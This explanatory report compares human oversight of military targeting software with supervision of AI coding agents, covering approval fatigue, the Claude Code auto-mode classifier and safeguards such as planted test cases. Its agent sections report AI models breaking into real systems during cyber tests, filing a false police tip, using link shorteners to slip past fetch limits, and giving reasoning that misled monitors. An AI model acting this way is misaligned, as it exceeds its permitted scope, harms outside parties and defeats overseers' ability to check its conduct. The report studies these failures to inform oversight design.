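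None of this shows that AI chose the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Semafor adds that AI mostly helped the military with unknown or moving targets, whereas the school was a fixed site already in the records. An analysis reported in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found no decisive role for a chatbot such as Claude. Other reports mention overreliance on AI but give no evidence of what the software did in this case. The officials who discounted the technology's role had an interest in protecting it, so the unreleased investigation could still reach a different conclusion.

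The software may even have given a useful warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the failure resembles the one on the Vincennes, where the correct altitude was on a screen and nobody acted on it. Semafor notes that an internet search could have prevented the strike. Such a search takes a minute or two, and even ten reviewers would have had that long for each target.

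Maven might still have contributed indirectly, because it helped to make 1,000 strikes a day possible, and that pace could have made re-checking seem to take too long. This is plausible, but no published evidence confirms it.

### Faster targeting with fewer checks

American policy had been giving speed more priority before the war. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy, and in March the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record to secure its long-term funding. Directive 3000.09 does little to limit the use of Maven, because the directive governs weapons and Maven only proposes targets.

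Meanwhile the Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. It is impossible to know whether those policies would have saved the school, but such a team could check whether a building was still in military use.

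### What AI companies allow the military to do

In his January strategy, Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued publicly on 26 February that current AI models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already restricted such uses, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

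The next day, hours before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the night Trump gave his order. It said its contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

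Both sides have a reasonable case. Elected governments answer for how they fight wars, and a company that could switch off a lawful operation would hold power that nobody voted for. But a company may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and declining to sell the model for a task it cannot do reliably is ordinary engineering caution. OpenAI tries to satisfy both positions by tying its limit to existing rules. This weakens the limit because the Pentagon writes some of those rules, including Directive 3000.09.

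Anthropic's exception would not have prevented the practice described in the Lavender reports either, because it covered weapons that attack without human involvement, and the officers in those reports approved every target. To address that practice, a contract would need terms on review time or on what the reviewer must examine. The supplier would also need a way to check whether the military was complying, and Amodei's answer to Bloomberg suggests that Anthropic had little ability to do so.

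### How the same software could reduce mistakes

The IDF says its tools lower the risk of error by showing analysts more of the relevant intelligence. This is right in principle. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that machine learning could help analysts decide much more accurately by combining sources into a fuller picture of a target. It also notes there was no sign of a process for correcting Lavender's model while the IDF was using it.

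Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military added more public information and strengthened its reviews of planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry remains until a person fixes it.

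Such flags could help reviewers use limited time better. Suppose ten reviewers face 1,000 targets in a day and have 240 working hours between them. If they treat every target alike, each gets about 14 minutes. If the software flags 50 targets with old or conflicting data, the reviewers could spend two hours on each of those and still have almost nine minutes for each of the others. This is a large gain if the flagged targets contain most of the errors, but if they don't, reviewers may relax about the 950 that look clean, as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no alert.

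The gain also depends on whether reviewers are allowed to delay a strike. The platform reportedly flagged old intelligence before the Minab strike too, and people went ahead. A flag that blocked a strike until someone re-verified the site would have been harder to ignore, though it would also have slowed the campaign.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. He considers it most important to assess strikes afterwards, because a military that does not do so cannot know whether a tool makes its strikes better or worse. Neither the IDF nor the Pentagon has published such an assessment for the tools it used in Gaza or Iran.

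## How people supervise AI agents in operational work

The IDF has not published how often its analysts reject targets that software suggests, but a comparable figure exists for AI coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A user gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, and the agent edits files and runs commands until it finishes, gets stuck or stops to ask a question. Other agents manage servers or make purchases. These agents' mistakes rarely cause immediate deaths, but they can erase a company's records or expose its secrets.

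### Four arrangements and what happens when nobody responds

A person who must approve each action is in the loop, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally required approval for every command and file change, so users could not leave a large task running unattended. Agents that handle transactions can request approval only before steps with real consequences. OpenAI calls these requests user confirmations.

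A user can also approve or reject a plan that the agent proposes. Once the user approves it, the agent chooses the individual steps. The user's position resembles that of a commander who sets the rules before any track appears.

Under monitoring with a stop control, an agent works without asking for approval while a person or another program watches and can interrupt it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person.

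The remaining arrangement is to review the agent's work afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated after-the-fact monitoring and reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) among the company's internal checks. A pull request does not change the main program until somebody accepts it, so the reviewer is in the loop for accepting the change, but not for the commands the agent ran while writing the code.

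| Arrangement | Position of the person | If the person does nothing for an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each action | In the loop | The agent waits |
| Approval of a plan | In the loop for the plan, at most on the loop for the steps | The agent waits to start, but once approved it carries on |
| Monitoring with a stop control | On the loop | The agent carries on |
| Review afterwards | Neither, while the agent works | Finished work waits, but anything already sent or deleted stays that way |

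### How often people approve

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. To find out whether users are checking, somebody has to plant a dangerous request and see whether they reject it.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers refused it about 17 per cent of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

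Skitka's students did better, resisting about a third of their aid's wrong instructions, but they had accurate gauges beside the prompts and a much simpler task. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. Users might be more careful with their own files, or less careful because they are busy. Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product, but the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is what its engineers had already called "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

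Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent. If the figures are comparable, the share of requests that users refuse has fallen from 7 to 3 per cent. The agent may have become better at proposing safe commands. But many users had told the program to stop asking about certain commands, so a higher proportion of the remaining requests should have been unusual.

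These exemptions are often very broad. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of those rules covered practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off. A Patriot commander chooses the mode before a battle, but a Claude Code user can change it mid-task, perhaps out of annoyance with the requests.

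Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of them. A plan is easier to read than a command, and users know better than anyone what they wanted done. Some rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another approach. The rejection rate shows that users read plans. Anthropic gives no figure for how often people notice a dangerous plan, so it is unclear whether users would catch the planted command in one.

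### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

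People tend to move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic attributes this to a "steady accumulation of trust", but cautions that the program asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit their preferences (reposted in The Greek Courier, 2026). Long-term users may also differ from beginners who tried the program and gave up.

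Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users interrupt when something seems unusual, which could explain the rise in interruptions. Interruptions could also rise because users who no longer approve each step can't stop the agent by refusing approval, so they have to interrupt it. The study counts interruptions but not the mistakes that users should have stopped and didn't, so it cannot show whether experienced users supervise well.

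The agent also does some of this work itself by stopping to ask for clarification. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog summary of the study, Claude Code did this twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps when the instructions are ambiguous, but not when the agent makes a mistake and gives no sign of noticing it.

### A second model takes over the approvals

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier, a separate AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky, now checks each step before it runs. In the test with paid testers, it blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands. It also blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it had allowed.

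By the same numbers, a person would have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them (about 5 per cent). A system that blocked every command rejected by either the classifier or the tester would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. As with Skitka's pairs of students, the second checker was poor at catching what the first had missed.

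Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is less convincing because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may flag different things in each mode.

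If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program goes back to asking the user. This leaves the user with the hardest cases, as Bainbridge warned, and the evidence above suggests users were not good checkers to begin with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Real break-ins during simulated exercises

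In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Its longer assessment in September added a fourth case. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

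One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Another attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped once it worked out that they were real. In the case added in September, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Individual runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human messages between the models' steps. Supervision in practice meant reviewing the runs afterwards, which was slow. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, which dated from January and was not discovered until August. A second search covered 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude reviewed them because no human staff could have read that many.

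Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It later regretted relying on "what Claude said it believed". Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in favour of continuing and had acted recklessly.

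The misconfiguration still matters, because Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions, and it arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

### The tip to Philadelphia police

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, were milder. During tests and internal work, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

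In the best-known case, a test on 18 July had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

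The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the delay was 81 days by the dates in the reports. Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

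Whoever wrote the test's instructions prohibited whole kinds of action, much as a commander might decide to treat every silent aircraft as hostile. The list was sensible and covered most ways to cause trouble, but it failed on one page that nobody was watching.

### What agent supervisors share with weapon crews

People who supervise AI agents face a similar volume of decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the program, and says that permission requests can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes. The pace depends on the agent's productivity, so the work is more like checking a long list of proposed bombing targets than responding to a saturation attack, in which the enemy sets the pace.

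People also come to trust an agent because it has usually been right. Each harmless request makes the next one look more routine, and the testers refused less often as their sessions went on. The Army told Patriot crews to trust their system, whereas users of coding agents seem to develop the same trust without being told to. Their trust is often reasonable, since most requests are harmless, but they also trust the rare dangerous one.

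Unclear system state causes trouble in both settings. In the September incidents, live systems appeared inside a simulation, the reverse of the November 1979 alarm, when simulated data appeared on live warning screens. Ordinary confusion is probably more common. In one session at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. To catch it, a person clicking "approve" would have needed to know what that role allowed, just as the tactical director near Karbala needed to know what readying the launchers would do.

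Developers can refuse more freely than military operators, because rejecting an agent's command does not mean disobeying an order or letting a missile through. Their pressure to approve commands comes from wanting to finish the work. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, and an employer who notices that difference may not want developers to return to slower checking.

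### Where the comparison breaks down

Most coding agents can wait overnight for approval, though this delays the work by a night, whereas an approaching bomber forces a quick decision. Developers can also test a change on a copy of the software before customers see it, and they can undo a bad change because they keep earlier versions of their code. When approval is ineffective for this kind of work, it is usually because people don't use the time they have.

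That advantage disappears once an agent acts on the outside world. Nobody could recall the malicious package from the 15 systems that had installed it, or undo the weeks that a false tip sat in police records. Damage can also spread quickly inside a company. In another session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran. A person who planned to step in when something looked wrong might have had only seconds to stop the agent.

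Unlike a track label, an agent can also explain itself. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a supervisor can read it or ask questions. In the case of the company that shared the fictional target's name, the model's reasoning correctly identified the company as real, so anyone reading along could have seen the problem.

But the explanation can mislead the person or program reading it. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. New monitors that Anthropic tested to read such reasoning would have missed the incident because this description led them to rule out real harm. The model's later answers were also unreliable, since they acknowledged possible harm more readily when it was told that no outside observer would see them. Like the Vincennes crew's testimony, an agent's account of its own conduct is useful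 evidence that needs to be checked against the record of what happened.

The largest difference is that AI agents are less predictable than Patriot. Patriot's identification software used fixed point values, so the same signals should have produced the same label each time. Its faults were serious, but testers could find one, and the Army could in principle have taught every crew about it. An agent given the same task twice may do different things. Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a separate British government test, in which it had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model that stopped when it discovered that its targets were real may have done so by luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

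This makes a good record harder to interpret. If an agent misbehaves in 9 runs out of 43, the chance that five test runs all look clean is

(34 ÷ 43)⁵ ≈ 0.31

If an AI agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a tester who runs it 43 times has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. This assumes that the test resembles real use. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not include an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, which is roughly what the models encountered.

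An agent may also look for a way around a barrier. Anthropic calls this "persistence" and says it accounts for most of the behaviour disclosed in October. For example, Claude used link-shortening services to avoid limits on which web pages it could fetch. A Patriot battery under a hold-fire order, by contrast, does not search for another launcher. An agent that is refused one action may try another way to do the same thing, so its supervisor needs to check the next request as carefully as the last.

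An agent's behaviour also changes when a company replaces the model. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. Someone who has spent months learning one model's habits may know much less about its successor, even though the interface looks the same.

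## Safeguards that keep a human decision effective

Weapon crews and people who supervise AI agents both lose effective authority when they lack information, time, skill, a working control or the freedom to refuse. Each safeguard below protects at least one of these conditions, but some have stronger evidence than others. Airports have tested planted cases on hundreds of staff over several years, while the evidence for protecting people who refuse comes mostly from accidents.

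### Inaction as the safe default

A default is safe if nothing harmful happens when the supervisor does nothing. It gives the supervisor time to decide, because a confused or absent person cannot approve something by accident. Near Karbala in 2003, the standby status kept Patriot missiles in their launchers until somebody gave an order. In air defence, though, waiting to fire protects friendly aircraft but endangers an airfield under attack.

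Most AI agents can wait, so treating an unanswered request as a refusal suits them better. The agent should then be able to stop without leaving damage behind. This takes some engineering, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. Waiting for approval causes delays, which tempt users to turn the requests off altogether, so it makes sense to save them for actions that are hard to undo.

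### Confirmation from an independent source

A second source improves a supervisor's information if it can fail independently of the first. In June 1980, a direct feed from the sensors gave Strategic Air Command such a source.

An independent source for checking an agent is one the agent did not write, such as a server's log or a bank's record of a payment. Asking the agent whether it succeeded only consults the same source again. A second AI model can help, as Anthropic's classifier did, but models with similar training may miss the same things. Every extra source also costs money and produces false alarms.

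Evidence on whether a second human reviewer helps is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites the second result and explains that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Two people reviewing an agent would probably be more useful with different jobs. One could check what a command does while the other checks whether anybody asked for it.

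### Displays that show which inputs are failing

The crew of the Gettysburg needed to know that their identification equipment was dropping replies. A better display would have marked each source as working, out of date or missing, beside the label that depended on it. Experiments the Navy ran after the Vincennes incident support showing officers the evidence behind an assessment, but they did not test cases where inputs were failing.

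An overall confidence score is a poor safeguard because it doesn't show which input to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that participants who saw how confident a simulated AI was whenever it was uncertain did no better than those who saw only its explanations.

An agent's approval screen could show whether the agent is connected to live systems, which of its tools have failed, how old its data is and whose permissions it is using. Too many warnings would make the important ones easy to miss. The software also has to detect its own faults, and intermittent faults are the hardest to detect.

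### Control points between manual and automatic

Control points let an operator intervene without taking over the system or shutting it down, so the operator keeps a working control. Aegis has more control points than Patriot, but their effect is hard to isolate because the Navy also trains its operators differently from the Army.

An agent could be allowed to read files and edit a copy freely, but require approval before deleting or sending anything or making a payment. Its supervisor could also pause one task or withdraw one permission without stopping the rest. People could lose track of these settings, however. Standby was also a control point, and the tactical director near Karbala did not realise what lifting it would do. A few settings, each with a plain statement of what will happen next, are probably better than many.

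### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some interfaces hide the machine's answer until the person has recorded their own. This preserves people's skill by making them use it, and it gives them a basis for disagreeing with the machine.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that withheld an AI's suggestion at first. They asked 199 online participants to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Some answered before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people in these three groups picked out the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once and 49 per cent for people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study did not show that answering first works better than a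 short wait. Across all questions, people using these designs did no better than those given immediate explanations, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI gave the right assessment in two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group made its own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other made its judgement afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment while it was on the screen.

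| Share of people who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement in both cases, AI right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The difference in the middle row is not statistically significant. People who judged first made better judgements when the AI was wrong, but they lost much of that benefit once they saw its wrong answer. They also went without help when the AI was right.

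Experts may hold on to their first answers more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first recorded a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer, but were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimates towards the AI's, even when this made them less accurate. They moved further under time pressure.

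These results suggest that judging first makes people more independent of the machine but no better at telling when it is wrong. That independence is useful where wrong advice does far more harm than right advice does good. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes judging first for accountants who use language models, but leaves open whether doing so reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first guess.

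Before reading an agent's plan, a supervisor could write down which files or accounts the task should touch. Nobody could do this for hundreds of commands a day, but it is practical for a few large tasks.

### Planted test cases

Airports regularly test security screeners through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to flag a suspicious object, the system immediately shows whether the object was inserted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a set level.

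The tests measure skill and may also improve attention. Chen and Howe cite a simulated baggage search in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to report a target and does not consistently affect their ability to recognise one. Reluctance increased more in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Telling a reviewer after each harmless request that it was harmless might therefore make the problem worse.

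*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the largest body of evidence, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found a higher share of the planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items carried by testers in almost 1,200 covert tests. Detection rates were lower in the covert tests, however, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of planted images will probably find a smaller share of real threats.

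With about 100 planted images per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

Planted threat images can look unrealistic, so screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate 600 planted images and found that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

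Laboratory studies disagree about whether planted cases improve the detection of real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding displays with known targets helped the students find more of the ordinary Ts, with hardly any false alarms. But when students searched for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the planted displays.

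Chen and Howe found no such clear benefit. They compared double reading with having one person check each image and spend the time saved on planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, planted targets led people to report more real targets and more false alarms, so people were no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They tested few people, and the result shows only that planted targets did not clearly beat a second reader for the same amount of work.

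An agent's software could occasionally show a reviewer a planted dangerous command and block it whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic did this once with paid testers. Repeating the test regularly would show whether a particular reviewer was getting worse. The tests should cover many kinds of harm, since practice at spotting file deletions may not help a reviewer notice a leaked password. At the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, a reviewer who handles 400 requests a day would see about 12 planted ones daily and reach 100 in nine working days.

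### Regular manual practice

Operators can protect their skills by taking manual control for part of every shift, as Bainbridge proposed, though she did not measure how much practice they need. The practice should include unexpected situations, which the Patriot crews' routine drills lacked.

People who supervise coding agents could write some code themselves and rehearse recovering from a serious failure, such as by restoring a deleted database without the agent's help. This takes time they could spend on faster work, and they will make mistakes while they practise. A company could limit the damage by having them practise on copies of its systems.

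### Protection for people who refuse or abort

An operator who expects to be punished for stopping a system may not press the stop button, even if it works. An organisation can protect the freedom to refuse by letting people stop a task without permission and not punishing stops made in good faith. Investigators questioned Petrov's conduct after he correctly judged an alarm to be false, which could easily discourage the next officer from doing the same.

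The available experiments test incentives, not protection from punishment. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to judge 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice to 7 per cent. Across several of the studies, payment also made people more likely to override the advice and more accurate when they had it. Accountability had no such clear effect on the pilots in Mosier's study.

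Protecting people who refuse an action will lead to some needless stops. In air defence a needless stop can let a missile through, while with coding agents it usually delays work. An employer who ranks developers by how much agent-written code they accept penalises refusal, regardless of its stated policy. A refusal should also cover the purpose of an action, because the agent may otherwise pursue it another way.

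### Limits fixed before deployment

Setting a limit in advance lets people make the decision when they have hours to think. A weapons-hold zone works this way, and network isolation would have done the same for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which lacked it.

The system must be unable to cross the limit. Written instructions did not keep Claude from sending the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but a technical block on all outgoing forms would have. An agent can also be given a read-only account, a spending cap or a maximum number of deletions per hour. Such limits will sometimes block useful work, so somebody must decide who may lift them. If the supervisor can lift a limit with one click in the middle of a task, it becomes another permission request.

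### Measured override and error-catching rates

The share of proposals that people reject is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite reporting that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2 per cent of the time with RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18 per cent of the people it rated as high risk went on to reoffend, a figure that officials do not see when they use the software. The officials may be accepting the ratings blindly, but these figures do not prove it. The override rate covers all ratings, not only the high-risk ones, and a high-risk rating can be useful even if only 18 per cent of those who receive it reoffend, provided that other prisoners reoffend much less often.

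Two other rates are more informative:

catch rate = harmful actions stopped ÷ harmful actions shown

false-stop rate = harmless actions stopped ÷ harmless actions shown

Catch rates and false-alarm rates should be read together, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied could not provide a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

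These measurements show whether a reviewer has the conditions needed to use their power, but they don't give the reviewer more of it. Results from small samples can be misleading. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted commands, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written several of these ideas into law. *Article 14* of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

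Article 14 of the AI Act covers information and a working control fairly well. It lets overseers reject an output but does not protect them from an employer who dislikes the rejection, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even when the experimenters had told them to verify every one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on companies that provide AI, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

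The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a wrong match could do serious harm in those settings.

The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Under them, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public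 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

European standards bodies contributed to the delay by missing two deadlines for the technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that they had since published one standard, on quality management. The law excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a Patriot battery. Article 14 would usually not cover a coding agent either, unless someone used it for one of the high-risk purposes.

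### Reviewing 400 actions a day

Several of these safeguards depend on how much a reviewer has to check. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 400 actions a day, and four of them are harmful. A reviewer who checks all 400 catches 20 per cent of the harmful ones. If the reviewer checks only the 40 actions with the highest potential impact, those include three of the four harmful ones, and the extra time for each one raises the catch rate to 60 per cent.

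checking all 400: 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 harmful actions caught per day

checking the top 40: 3 × 0.60 = 1.8 harmful actions caught per day

A reviewer with 400 minutes has one minute per action in the first case and ten in the second. Harmful actions also make up 7.5 per cent of the shorter list instead of 1 per cent, which should make the reviewer less reluctant to report one. Even so, 2.2 harmful actions a day get through.

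The shorter list is better only if the sorting puts more than a third of the harmful actions on it. If only one of the four harmful actions reaches the list, the reviewer catches 0.6 a day, fewer than by checking everything. If none does, the reviewer catches nothing and may believe the agent is behaving perfectly.

The agent should therefore not sort its own actions, since it might misjudge or misdescribe the same ones it gets wrong. A reviewer could also check a random sample of the other 360 actions. A sample of twenty a day would include a given harmful action only about once in 18 days, so it would reveal a bad sorting rule slowly and rarely stop the harm.

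Shorter sessions could also help. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes during longer sessions. *Newsletter 19* (2018) from CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection fell by 2 per cent in the first ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster.

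### When no reviewer can act in time

A reviewer has to notice a problem, understand it and stop it before the damage becomes permanent. If the reviewer takes 20 seconds to notice an alert and a minute to understand it, and the stop takes ten seconds to work, the response takes 90 seconds. An agent with the right permissions can delete a company's records in less time. A Patriot crew may have even less time to judge a ballistic missile. More training might shorten the response a little, but a stop button doesn't help if the action finishes before anyone can press it.

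One safeguard is to limit what the system can do. A company can deny its agent permission to delete records, or hold every deletion for a day so that someone can reverse it. Armed forces can restrict automatic fire to places and times where friendly aircraft should not be.

The other choice is to accept automation openly, as armed forces have good reason to do in defence against ballistic missiles. The organisation would then state that nobody checks individual actions, test how often the system errs, and name the people who set its limits and answer for the results. A reviewer who has too little time to judge each decision adds no protection and gives the organisation someone to blame when the system fails.
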